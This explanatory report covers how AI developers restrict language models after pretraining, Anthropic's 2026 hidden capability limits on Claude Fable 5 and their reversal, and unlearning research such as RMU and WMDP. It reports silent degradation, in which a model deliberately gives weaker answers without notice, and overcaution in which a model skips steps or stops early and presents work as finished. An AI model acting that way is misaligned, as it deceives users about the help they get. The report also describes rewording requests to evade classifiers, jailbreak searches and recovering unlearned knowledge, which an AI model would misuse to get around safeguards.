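# Disclosing what AI developers remove from their models after pretraining

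## What can be removed from a model after pretraining, and what a disclosure would say

Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, routinely limit what a model can or will do before they sell access to it, and they often adjust the limits afterwards. A developer may train a model to refuse questions about weapons, try to remove its knowledge of dangerous viruses, reduce its ability to break into computers, or keep it from discussing certain political subjects. *Restriction* here means any deliberate change that reduces a model's knowledge or abilities, or makes it less likely to use them. Developers differ widely in how much they tell the public about these restrictions.

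A model acquires most of its knowledge in *pretraining*, the first and longest stage of training, in which it learns to predict text from a very large collection. Each wrong prediction slightly changes the *weights*, the numbers that make up the model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by over 100 independent experts, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. *Post-training* is all the later training that shapes how the pretrained model behaves. The developer shows the model examples of good answers, or rewards some outputs and penalises others. A product such as ChatGPT is a system that combines several models, including GPT-5, with a chat window, web access and filters. Developers can add restrictions during post-training or in the surrounding product. They can also keep dangerous text out of the pretraining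 collection, but then the model never learns the material and there is nothing to remove.

### Where a developer can apply a restriction

Refusal training, the most familiar method, changes the model's weights during post-training so that it declines certain requests. The user normally sees the refusal. Older ChatGPT models either complied fully or refused outright. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* describes the softer training introduced with GPT-5, which penalises answers that break OpenAI's policies (more heavily for worse breaches) and otherwise rewards helpfulness. OpenAI's example is a request for the current, battery and wiring needed to ignite fireworks. The older o3 model calculated the figures. GPT-5 withheld them, explained why, and offered a circuit template without numbers. Without the explanation, a user might have mistaken that reply for a weak answer.

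*Unlearning* is training meant to make a model lose particular knowledge without rebuilding it from scratch. The developer assembles a *forget set*, the data that tells the method what the model should lose. In the simplest version, which Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, call gradient ascent, the developer runs ordinary training in reverse on the forget set, so that every step makes the original text less probable. This tends to damage everything else as well, so most versions add a second body of text that the model should keep, and minimise

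L = L_f + λL_r

where L_f falls as the forget-set text becomes less probable, L_r rises as the model gets worse on the text it should keep, and λ sets the balance. Unlearning changes the weights. Nothing alerts the user, who simply gets a wrong or empty answer. The choice of forget set matters a great deal: Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026), in *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, found in experiments on songs and books that it determines both what a model can unlearn and what else suffers. A forget set about poison gas could plausibly take some harmless chemistry with it.

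Developers can use less computing power with *parameter-efficient fine-tuning*, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small number of additional ones. The added weights alter the model's calculations much as a change to the original weights would, but the developer can detach them later, and users see no sign of them.

A *steering vector* is a direction added to a model's internal activity while it runs, to push its behaviour one way. The weights don't change. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes how to find one by recording the activity during responses that show a trait, such as flattery, and during responses that do not, then taking the difference. Subtracting that difference while the model writes weakens the trait. It can also make the model worse in general, as a version of *Persona vectors* on the forum LessWrong acknowledges, and *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026)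 describes the effect as fragile and very sensitive to the strength of the push. An attentive user might notice that the model performs worse, but probably wouldn't know why.

Developers also write a *system prompt*, standing instructions that they place before every conversation. This too leaves the weights untouched, and a developer can rewrite it at any time. Users can read it only if the developer publishes it or somebody gets the model to repeat it. A change to a system prompt may affect only one product. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that tests showed some worse responses to users talking about suicide and self-harm, and that Anthropic largely dealt with the problem by updating the system prompt of claude.ai, its own chat site. A business that connects its software directly to the model writes its own system prompt, so it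 would not receive the fix.

The outermost layer is the *classifier*, a separate model that labels requests or answers, for example as dangerous. The system may then block the request or hand it to a weaker model, called a *fallback*, with or without telling the user. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights, but Fable 5, the version on general sale, has extra classifiers for areas such as cybersecurity and biology. When one is triggered in Anthropic's apps, an older model answers and the user gets a notice naming that model. Businesses that connect directly get a refusal with a category attached, unless they have set up their own fallback. Anthropic warned at launch that harmless requests would sometimes trigger the classifiers. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6, some biology and cybersecurity requests wait for an extra check, and the user may choose to retry with a faster, less capable model. Notice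 matters to customers. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reported that paying users objected when emotionally or legally sensitive conversations moved to a more conservative model than the one they had picked.

*Silent degradation* means giving a deliberately weaker answer without telling the user. In the first published version of the Fable 5 system card, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), Anthropic announced limits of this kind on requests about building frontier AI models. The company named prompt modification, steering vectors and parameter-efficient fine-tuning as possible methods. Within two days, it switched to a visible fallback.

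### Erasure and suppression

*Erasure* removes knowledge or a skill from a model's weights, while *suppression* leaves it there but keeps the model from expressing it. Steering vectors, system prompts and classifiers can only suppress, because they don't change the weights. *Position: Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) puts refusal training largely in the same category, even though it does change the weights. Unlearning aims at erasure but often falls short. In *Compared to What?* (2026), unlearned models relearned the removed facts much faster than a model never trained on them learned them. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) includes a middle grade for knowledge that training has weakened but not eliminated.

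Researchers have a stricter definition of success. Suppose a developer trained a model on a dataset D and wants to remove the influence of a forget set F. The benchmark is a second model, trained from scratch on D without F. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, argue that "unlearning" should refer only to methods that bring the altered model within a stated distance τ of that benchmark:

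Dist(unlearned model, retrained model) ≤ τ

On this definition, a model's refusal to answer questions about F is little evidence that F has been removed. The retrained model might still answer such a question correctly because the same fact appears elsewhere in D, and a model that refuses every such question would then be further from the benchmark than one that answers. Retraining at this scale is usually too expensive to try. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) stresses that engineers also cannot find a fact in the weights and delete it as they would a row in a database. It adds that even retraining removes only the documents someone has listed, so it cannot target a general pattern that the model has pieced together from many sources, such as how to synthesise a toxic molecule.

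How much the difference between removal and suppression matters depends on who holds the weights. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an *open-weight model*, so they can leave out the developer's classifiers and system prompt, and weaken the model's refusals with further training. If the model stays on the developer's own computers, suppression may be enough for many purposes. Ren and colleagues similarly argue that a data-protection law may require real removal, while keeping hazardous instructions from users may require only control over the output.

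A developer can restrict a model's knowledge, skills or viewpoints. Knowledge is the easiest to test because there are right answers, but one fact can be hard to separate from related ones. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that must forget that Paris is the capital of France should also stop placing the Eiffel Tower in the French capital. A model learns a skill, such as finding flaws in software, from a great many examples, and it can keep the skill after losing every example that taught it. A developer can restrict a viewpoint without removing any knowledge or skill. The model may still be able to set out an argument but avoid it, or always give one side. People may dispute whether the developer removed a bias or added one, because viewpoints have no agreed right answers.

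Models also lose things that nobody meant to remove. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) gave models the same multiple-choice questions before and after further training and counted the answers that went from right to wrong, correcting for lucky guesses. Losses were mostly low to moderate across almost 30 combinations of model and training. When the training taught models to follow instructions, losses were largest on questions about culture and general knowledge. The researchers caution that when an answer becomes wrong, the knowledge may still be there but harder to draw out. An experiment in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) also suggests that forgotten facts can remain in the model. Training a pretrained model on new facts made its recall of old ones collapse, but removing the strongest direction from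 each weight update brought the old facts back, while removing a random direction did not. Accidental forgetting can therefore be a form of suppression. It may look just like a deliberate restriction from outside, so evidence of intent has to come from the developer's records.

### One chemistry question, five causes

Developers usually stack several of these measures so that one catches what another misses. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) calls this defence-in-depth. Stacking makes the cause of a poor answer hard to identify. In an invented example, an attendant at a public swimming pool finds that two kinds of chlorine tablet have got wet in the same bin. She asks a shop's chatbot which gases they could give off and how long to air the storeroom before anyone goes in. The chatbot replies that mixing pool chemicals can be dangerous and that she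 should consult the label, which is true but doesn't answer her questions.

Refusal training could be responsible. In that case, the developer rewarded the model for withholding details about toxic gases, and the model also withheld them when asked how to avoid the gases. The chemistry would still be in the weights, and a differently worded question might elicit it.

Or the developer ran unlearning with a forget set on chemical weapons. Chlorine was one of the first chemical weapons, so the set included papers on it, and the model can no longer connect the tablets with the gas. Rewording the question will probably not help much.

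A third possibility is silent degradation, where the developer has used a steering vector or a few extra weights to make the model's answers vaguer when a request looks like chemistry.

The shop may also have written a system prompt telling the chatbot to refer all safety questions to the label. In that case the AI developer had no part in the decision, and the attendant would get a full answer from the same model on another site.

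A classifier may also have flagged the words about gas in a closed room, so that a weaker model wrote the reply. This is the only cause she might learn of right away, if the shop's software passes on the notice.

The model may also have lost the fact by accident or never learned it, without anyone restricting anything. She cannot tell from the wording of the reply what happened, so she doesn't know whether to rephrase the question, try another chatbot, complain to the shop or ring the supplier.

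### What a disclosure would say

To clear this up, a disclosure would have to answer five questions. The same questions apply equally well to a drug label or a social network's report on deleted posts.

1. What did the developer remove? "Bomb-making" is too loose an answer. Yoon and colleagues point out that it could mean step-by-step instructions alone or a good deal of ordinary chemistry besides.
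2. By what means? This largely settles whether the removed thing is still in the weights, and who could bring it back.
3. On whose decision? It may have been the developer's, a government's, or that of a business further down the line, like the pool shop.
4. Who was told? A notice on the screen at the moment of the restriction reaches people who will never open a technical document.
5. Who could check? Someone who can only type questions has far less to go on than someone with the weights, or with a copy of the model from before the change.

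A developer would usually give the answers in a *model card*, which is published with a model and describes its training, tests, limits and safeguards, or in a *system card*, which also covers the product built around the model.

Different readers need different things from a disclosure. A user like the pool attendant mostly needs to know, when the answer arrives, that a restriction has shaped it and where else to look for help. A business building on the model needs to know which tasks the restriction affects and whether it applies to the business's own connection or only to the developer's app. It also needs warning of changes, since a new classifier can break a working product. Researchers need to know the method and the exact version, because otherwise they may publish results that reflect the filters and attribute them to the model. The Fable 5 system card marks, for each evaluation,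 whether Anthropic ran it with or without the safeguards.

Regulators are more likely to ask who decided on the removal and what evidence shows that it works. They may need details that the developer would not want to publish. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* accepts that some secrecy is necessary to protect trade secrets, but notes that it makes models harder for policymakers and independent researchers to study. Security is another reason for secrecy, since a precise public account of what triggers a classifier would help people get around it.

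## Anthropic's limits on cyber and AI-development skills in 2026, hidden and announced

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, relied on that security argument in June 2026, when it made its newest model give weakened answers to certain requests without telling the people asking. It stopped within days. Over the year, it restricted its models' skills in breaking into computers and building advanced AI, and it changed its methods several times. The public learned of each restriction from Anthropic, though in one case only on page 13 of a technical document.

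### Opus 4.7: a reduction during training

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to a limited group of security teams and providers of critical software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. It considered the model too good at hacking to sell to the public. That month it released a different model, Claude Opus 4.7, to everyone. In its launch post for Opus 4.7, the company mentioned that it had experimented with reducing that model's cyber skills during training.

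Because the experiment took place in training, any effect is in the weights, and no customer could switch it off. The remark doesn't establish whether the experiment worked or which method Anthropic used. Anthropic might have used unlearning, rewarded the model for declining security work, or left hacking exercises out of post-training. The skill would be much easier to recover in some of these cases than in others.

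Comparing test scores for Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview can't show how much Anthropic's experiment reduced Opus 4.7's hacking ability. Opus 4.7 was less capable overall, so it would probably have been worse at hacking anyway. To measure the reduction, a tester would need a second Opus 4.7 trained the same way but without the experiment, which only Anthropic could have. A security engineer who found the model bad at tracing a flaw in her company's software couldn't tell whether Anthropic had caused this.

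### Fable 5: three restrictions in the launch post, four in the system card

With Fable 5, released on 9 June, Anthropic instead left the hacking skill in the weights and screened requests with classifiers. Its launch post listed three areas in which flagged requests would go to Opus 4.8, its next most capable model, and promised to tell users whenever this happened. Anthropic expected the classifiers to flag requests in fewer than 5% of sessions.

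The cyber classifier covered every stage of an attack, from scouting a target to moving between machines inside its network. In biology and chemistry, most requests would fall back. Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but it was no longer confident that this was enough, because the new model could do real laboratory design work. One of its examples was predicting how a genetic change affects the assembly of a virus's outer shell, which is useful in gene therapy but could also help someone design a dangerous virus. The remaining area was *distillation*, collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a competing model.

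The cyber restriction seems to have worked well. According to Anthropic's system card, Mythos 5 scored far higher than Opus 4.8 at developing exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws, while Fable 5 scored about the same as Opus 4.8. Outside testers in a bug bounty spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats a safeguard on almost any request, and found none. However, the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short trial. The restriction left the underlying skill intact, so Anthropic could restore access for chosen customers by lifting the classifier, as it did for its Glasswing partners.

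The 319-page system card also described a fourth restriction, on requests aimed at developing frontier language models, such as building pretraining pipelines or the infrastructure for training across many machines, and designing AI chips. This was the silent degradation described earlier, with no notice and no fallback. In the original wording, which Willison quoted, Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

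The launch post mentioned none of this. It presented three areas as the ones the classifiers covered, right after the promise to inform users, so a reader would naturally have taken the list as complete. The post still listed only three areas after later updates.

In the card, Anthropic explained that it feared speeding up other developers who would build systems as risky as its own without comparable safeguards, though it was uncertain how severe that risk was. The concern had become more pressing because recent models could accelerate their own development. Anthropic's terms of service already prohibited customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but a technical limit would also restrain those most willing to break the terms.

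Early prototypes of the limits caused repeated reasoning failures in working copies of Mythos 5, similar to a problem that Anthropic calls "answer thrashing". The company also saw apparent distress, which it monitors in case its models' welfare matters morally. It measured no more apparent distress with the launched version than without the limits. Customers would most have wanted to know how much worse the limits made the model's answers, but Anthropic published no comparable figure for that.

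### The reversal

Criticism began within hours of the release. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) described complaints from researchers who build open models and from safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, called the hidden degradation "shockingly hostile", and Nathan Lambert, a researcher on open models, called it appalling. Behnam Neyshabur, who had helped lead Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, joked that the model would now become "a bit dumb" when someone working on Alzheimer's disease reached the AI part of the project.

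Anthropic backed down late on Wednesday 10 June, the day after the launch. It told Wired and Fortune that it had made the wrong tradeoff, and it apologised. Requests flagged as frontier AI development would now get the same visible fallback as those on hacking and biology.

The next day Anthropic revised the system card and recorded the change in an unusually informative list at the front. There it noted that an earlier version had described different safeguards, and it pointed to a passage that still discusses them. But it removed the estimate of 0.03% of traffic and the mention of steering vectors and the other methods. Readers who want the original terms now have to find them in posts by people who copied them at the time.

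Anthropic disclosed the limits but kept them, so the public still could not get Fable 5's best help with frontier AI development. Willison (2026) welcomed the new visibility but thought Anthropic should have dropped the whole category of refusals. In an update to Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert credited the company with a quick correction but said it did not fully repair the broken trust.

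### The argument for silence

In a statement from its developer account, which Willison reproduced, Anthropic explained that it had originally chosen an invisible safeguard because it wanted to release Fable 5 quickly. People can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. An invisible one can have a narrower target, so Anthropic said it could ship one sooner and flag very few harmless requests by mistake.

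Telling users when a classifier has flagged their request can lead to more false positives. Suppose an engineer at a rival company asks for help with a pretraining pipeline and sees a notice that a weaker model has answered. She can reword the request until the notice stops appearing, and a program can run thousands of such trials, improving on the wordings that work. To withstand this, the classifier must also catch disguised requests, which look a lot like ordinary programming, so the developer sets it to flag more and it catches more ordinary programming too. If the only sign of detection is a somewhat worse answer, the engineer's program has no clear result to learn from, and the classifier can stay narrow.

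The reasoning holds up, but it would apply at least as strongly to hacking and biological weapons, where Anthropic chose visible fallback from the start. Anthropic seems to have been better prepared in those areas. It had run visible classifiers on earlier models and was extending them, while the limit on AI development was new. If so, it kept the new limit silent mainly to meet a launch date. Consistent with this, Anthropic announced a visible replacement within a day and a half and warned users to expect more false positives.

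The secrecy was also incomplete, because Anthropic had published the topics and methods, which told attentive competitors what to look for. A large laboratory could give the same tasks to several models, or break a project into pieces that didn't look like frontier work. It would still have lacked Fable 5's unweakened answers for comparison, and detecting a slight weakening can take many trials, but it could run far more of them than a university group could. The secrecy therefore probably worked best against people Anthropic had little reason to fear, such as university researchers.

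### Objections to the hidden limit

Users cannot report mistakes made by a hidden limit. The cyber and biology classifiers made many mistakes, but users could see them. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that when its writer asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" the day after the launch, the system moved him to the weaker model. By the time the article was published, the same question got a normal reply. If the biology safeguard had been hidden, he would have received a slightly poor paragraph about protein and not suspected a mistake.

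Anthropic's traffic estimate only partly addresses this. If the limit affected 0.03% of traffic, or three requests in every 10,000, it cannot have wrongly weakened more than that. The figure does not show how many of those requests came from rival laboratories and how many from students with ambitious projects. Anthropic presumably based its claim of very few false positives on internal tests, but nobody outside the company could compare that claim with experience.

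Understanding AI also reported critics' fears that academics would be unable to measure the model properly or use it for research in the public interest. Much AI safety research involves training models, altering them and studying the results, and from the outside, this work is hard to distinguish from frontier development. Anthropic's examples were narrow, and most safety researchers may never have triggered the limit, but they could not know that. A researcher who gets a poor answer has to consider whether the idea was bad, the model was weak or the safeguard had affected the answer, and may sensibly choose another tool. Lambert, who builds models, wrote that he could not trust the model in his own field.

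Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reported that users also feared they had spent money on a model that did not do what they expected. Fable 5 cost about twice as much as Anthropic's Opus models, and people paid the difference for better answers.

Lambert's strongest criticism was that a model which becomes less intelligent without notifying its user is "categorically misaligned". In AI safety, a *misaligned* model is one that pursues aims its users or developers don't share. Here the model was doing what Anthropic wanted but working against its user. Anthropic was aware of this tension. Its system card assesses whether a misaligned Claude might undermine research at other AI developers, which it treats as one route to catastrophe. In the first edition, that passage had a footnote about the alignment of models with the hidden limits. Anthropic deleted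 the footnote as no longer relevant after it replaced those limits. Giving weaker help is different from doing deliberate damage, but a user would have trouble telling which had happened.

Others doubted that safety was the motive. Goldman noted that the release came just over a week after Anthropic confidentially filed for a stock-market listing. Ball wrote that the policy supported the view that talk of AI safety is hype to justify monopolistic behaviour. Lambert called the hidden limit a market-entrenchment tactic and asked why there was no visible classifier for AI research if the danger was real; Anthropic introduced one two days later.

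Anthropic's motive is hard to judge from the policy, because safety and commercial interest were both reasons to adopt it. Anthropic's argument could be correct even if the company profits from the policy. If rivals would build equally dangerous systems with weaker protection, slowing them down reduces the danger. But the argument depends on Anthropic's safeguards being better than those of the companies it hindered, which was Anthropic's own judgement.

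Jeremy Howard, who heads the non-profit research group fast.ai, objected to the imbalance of power in Anthropic using its best model for frontier research while weakening it for everyone else who tried to do the same. Later evidence suggests that the advantage is substantial. According to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the evaluation group METR estimated in November that AI was speeding up research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. An ability that nearly doubles the pace of AI research could plausibly be withheld on safety grounds, but it is also a large advantage for one private company to keep to itself.

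Visible fallback does not answer Howard's objection. In the June launch post, Anthropic offered vetted security and biology researchers a route to the unrestricted skills but mentioned no equivalent for people who study AI. AI researchers could at least now tell when the company had turned them away, which they need to know before they can appeal or go elsewhere.

### What visible fallback cost

Anthropic's warning about false positives was credible because its visible classifiers were already flagging harmless queries. The company had made them broad on purpose. It said in a later post on its biology safeguards that it had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked so that it could make the model available for other work. Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy".

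The classifiers improved over the summer. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported on 1 September that Anthropic expected Fable 5.1 to bring 85% fewer interventions on medical and biological questions, and that some users could see roughly 60% fewer on cybersecurity. The founder of a company that routes requests between AI models told Axios that his customers had wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interruptions. Such complaints give a developer a commercial reason to fix its classifiers, and a silent limit would have produced fewer of them. Complaints may not be the only reason for the improvement, since Anthropic had begun keeping traffic to its strongest models for 30 days, in part to find false positives itself.

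Fallback also makes it harder to measure how good Fable 5 is. A score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions, normally describes one model, but Opus 4.8 gives some of the answers when fallback is on. If testers turn fallback off, they have to decide whether a blocked question counts as a wrong answer. The AI newsletter The Batch compared the results in *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, using tests run by the evaluation company Vals AI. The table shows these results beside Anthropic's own figures.

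| Test (scores in %) | Mythos 5, without the safeguards | Fable 5, fallback answers counted | Fable 5, refusals counted as failures | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (software repairs) | 80.3 | 80 | – | 69.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 88.0 | 84.3 | – | 82.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 94.1 | 93.18 | 55.56 | – |
| Vals Index (overall score) | – | 75.14 | 74.92 | – |

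On the science test, Fable 5 scored 93.18% with fallback to Opus 4.8, close to the 94.1% that Anthropic reported for Mythos 5, so the score gave no sign of a restriction. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures, the score fell by nearly 38 points, so Opus 4.8 must have correctly answered more than a third of the questions. The higher score is a fair guide for customers who will have fallback switched on, but a poor guide to what Fable 5 itself will do for a chemist.

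The Vals Index barely moved, whichever way the tester counted, because few of its tasks involve restricted subjects. A business that looked only at the overall score would learn almost nothing about the classifiers.

Command-line work fell in between. Anthropic reported that a classifier stepped in on 20.9% of the Terminal-Bench trials and Opus 4.8 finished the task. Mythos 5 beat Opus 4.8 by 5.3 points on this test, while Fable 5 beat it by only 1.6. So the classifiers removed more than two-thirds of the improvement by stepping in on about a fifth of the trials. The test has only 89 tasks, so some of this disproportion may be chance. The stronger model's advantage may also lie mostly in work that resembles hacking.

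In another test, a model must rebuild a program from its compiled form. Anthropic gave no separate score for Fable 5 on this test because the cyber classifiers block that kind of task. Outside testers also ran into refusals on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions and still scored 53%, the highest score recorded up to then. It might have scored higher if it had answered them.

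These distortions are a problem, but testers could measure them because the classifiers left a record, which let Vals AI count refusals and publish two scores. Under the hidden limit of 9 June, a tester measuring Fable 5's skill at AI development would have seen a single low score, with no sign that the limit had affected it.

### Fable 5.2: an announced ceiling

Five months later, Anthropic restricted AI-research skills again and announced it at launch. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on 9 November, describes the two as the same underlying model, with strong cyber and biology safeguards on Fable. Anthropic also announced that it had held some of Fable 5.2's AI-research skills to about the level of Claude Opus 5.5, another of its models.

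That ceiling is high. In the system card for Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, Anthropic rated the model's ability in AI research and development as equal to or slightly above that of Mythos 5.1, the most capable model in the previous generation. Opus 5.5 was already on sale, so a rival laboratory that bought Fable 5.2 would get about as much help with the restricted skills as it could already buy, and would miss only the latest improvement. Fallback in June had a similar effect, since it gave people the best help available from an older public model.

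The best outside evidence for the size of that improvement comes from METR (2026), which tested a version of Mythos 5.2 before its release. METR judged it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, meaning those where success can be measured. It relied mainly on Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a task that involves training a small language model quickly, and on information from Anthropic's staff. It thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. METR worked without payment and wrote the first draft of its summary, which Anthropic reviewed and edited before publishing it in the system card.

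METR's finding seems to conflict with the announced ceiling. If Opus 5.5 is about as good at AI research as Mythos 5.1, and Mythos 5.2 is substantially better than that generation, then the version METR tested was apparently above the ceiling on at least some tasks. Anthropic may have added the limit after METR's observations, which date from 23 September, nearly seven weeks before the release. METR elsewhere calls the version it tested "Model 3 Early". Alternatively, the limit may cover skills that METR's main task doesn't exercise, or it may apply to Fable and not to Mythos.

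The system card reports how capable the model is, including METR's summary, results on biological and cyber risks, and Anthropic's own index of general capability. To work out how much the company had removed, an outsider would need scores on the same tests with and without the limit, which the card does not provide. The card also omits the stage of training at which Anthropic applied the limit. Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews these cards in detail, found no meaningful difference between its section on training and those in earlier cards. The section in the Fable 5 card is a short, general account of data collection, filtering and post-training, and does not mention reducing any skill.

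The stage determines who has the unrestricted version. If Anthropic weakened the skill in the weights that the two models share, customers with access to Mythos 5.2 have the weaker model too, and the full skill remains only in any earlier copies the company kept. If it used a separate set of added weights or a steering vector, it can remove the limit for anyone it chooses, including its own researchers. Howard's complaint about the balance of power is much stronger in that case.

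Whether a limit comes from a classifier or from training also affects what users see. In June Anthropic promised a notice every time Fable 5 fell back to another model. A classifier can trigger such a notice because it acts on a particular request. Training that reduces a skill weakens it in every answer, so no particular request would trigger a notice. If Anthropic limited Fable 5.2 this way, the limit is public, but users can't see it when they use the model. A researcher who missed the announcement would then be in much the same position as one who had missed page 13 of the June card.

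### The sabotage claims of November

In late November, users accused Claude of sabotaging their work. Anthropic denied it and attributed the behaviour to overcaution. A model trained to avoid harm can mistake a harmless task for a risky one and do less than the user asked, although nobody intended it to fail at that task. It may leave out a step, or stop early and present the result as finished.

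Such an answer could look exactly like the silent degradation of June, which made the accusation plausible and the denial hard to check. Anthropic had once announced that it would weaken answers without telling anyone, so users had reason to consider the possibility again. Some also remembered developers' complaints from earlier in the year, reported by Goldman, that unannounced changes had made Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, worse.

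On the other hand, Anthropic had disclosed the June limit before anyone caught it, and had then publicly promised to make such limits visible. Secretly breaking that promise would have been a considerable risk for a company preparing to sell shares. This makes the denial more believable, but an argument about incentives is much weaker evidence than a test.

The writer Drew Breunig pointed out that a model's confession that it has been holding back proves nothing. A language model writes what is likely to follow from the conversation so far. When a frustrated user accuses it of holding back, it is likely to apologize and admit it, whether or not the accusation is true. The model also ordinarily has no record of what its developer did to it. If Anthropic had applied a steering vector or attached extra weights, the text of the conversation would not show it. For the same reason, users could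 not have relied on a denial from Claude either.

Repeatedly giving the same tasks to the suspect model and to a copy known to be unrestricted would provide better evidence. Anthropic could do that in an afternoon, but its customers have no unrestricted copy. They can show that Claude did a job badly, but would have great difficulty showing why.

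## Hazardous knowledge and what developers can truthfully say was removed

Anthropic described its 2026 restrictions as reducing or limiting skills, and did not say that it had deleted anything. Researchers often talk of removing knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. "Removal" can mean that the model no longer answers questions about the subject, that nobody could recover the knowledge from its weights, or that the model never learned it. A developer needs different evidence for each claim. For the best-studied unlearning methods, the evidence mostly supports only the first claim, which is the weakest.

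### RMU and its scores

Much of the research in this area relies on a test and a method that Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) published in *The WMDP Benchmark*. The test, called the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), has 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, each with four options, so a model that guesses gets about 25%. Experts wrote the questions about knowledge that borders on weapons work, because a public test on the most dangerous material would have helped attackers.

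The method is *representation misdirection for unlearning*, or RMU. Its forget set for biology was research papers used to write the biology questions, and for cybersecurity it was material from GitHub, where programmers publish code. RMU also needs a *retain set*, text on which the model's behavior should not change. Li and colleagues used Wikipedia articles.

Like most unlearning methods, RMU minimises a weighted sum of two losses, here L_forget + αL_retain. But it works on the model's *activations*, the numbers that one layer passes to the next as the model reads, and not on the probability of the text:

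L_forget = average over forget-set words t of ‖A_new(t) − c·u‖²

L_retain = average over retain-set words t of ‖A_new(t) − A_old(t)‖²

A_new(t) is the activation at one chosen layer when the model in training reads the word t, and A_old(t) is the activation at the same layer in an untouched copy. The double bars with a 2 denote squared distance. The direction u is random and fixed, c sets how far RMU pushes the activations along u, and α sets the balance between the two losses. Training pushes the model's activations on dangerous text towards a meaningless point, so that later layers have difficulty processing them, and keeps its activations on ordinary text close to what they were.

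No term in this formula measures whether the weights still store a fact, and scrambling the model's activations is enough to lower the loss. Li and colleagues also found that they needed to change only three layers, leaving the rest of the weights unchanged.

RMU worked well, judged by test scores. The table shows percentage scores before and after RMU. It includes MMLU, a general exam across dozens of academic subjects, to check whether RMU affected the model's other knowledge.

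| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

Scores on the hazardous-knowledge questions fell most of the way to the level of random guessing, while MMLU dropped by only one or two points. Li and colleagues also tried three older methods on Zephyr, which lowered the biology score less and lowered MMLU by 7 to 17 points. Given these results, a developer could truthfully write that the model now fails most hazardous-knowledge questions of this kind.

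### Whether the knowledge had left the weights

Li and colleagues did look for hidden knowledge. They trained simple classifiers to pick out the right answer from the unlearned model's activations, but the classifiers did only slightly better than chance. They also ran an automated search for wordings that would get an answer from Yi-34B. The search succeeded within 50 steps on the original model, but the unlearned model was still producing gibberish after 2,500.

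Neither result is strong evidence of removal. The search covered one question from each of two subjects, and Li and some of the same colleagues later used hand-written prompts to get answers from RMU models. The classifiers read activations, which RMU scrambles, so they would probably have failed even if every fact had remained in the weights.

A better test came from Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* They began with a definition. Suppose the question is whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. An unlearning method has removed the answer if the weights would have come out no different, apart from the usual randomness of training, had the true year been the other one. In symbols,

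I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where Y is the true answer, θ the weights before unlearning, U(θ) the weights afterwards, and I the *mutual information*, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another.

Researchers cannot rerun pretraining in a world where the organisation has a different birthday, so Deeb and Roger devised a substitute. They collected facts that are independent of one another, such as the years of unrelated events, so that knowing some doesn't help in guessing the rest. They made a model unlearn all of them, then split the facts into two groups, T and V, retrained the model on T, and tested it on V. If unlearning had removed the V facts, retraining on T could not restore them, because T neither contains nor implies them. If the model had only learned to get such facts wrong, retraining on T should undo that, and the V facts should return as well.

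Deeb and Roger found that retraining a model on some of the removed facts also brought back others. They retrained on 628 facts and tested on 157, mainly using the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. The unlearning methods they tried were RMU, gradient ascent with a retain set, and training on wrong answers. For knowledge from pretraining, every method left the model able to recover at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining. The share of knowledge recovered may be somewhat lower, because guessing alone gives 25% accuracy. For example, if the original model scored 60% after retraining and the unlearned model scored 53%, the unlearned model would have regained about four-fifths of the original's lead over guessing. Stronger unlearning didn't help much, and the event dates still came back when RMU was strong enough to cut accuracy on the retained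 material to 25%.

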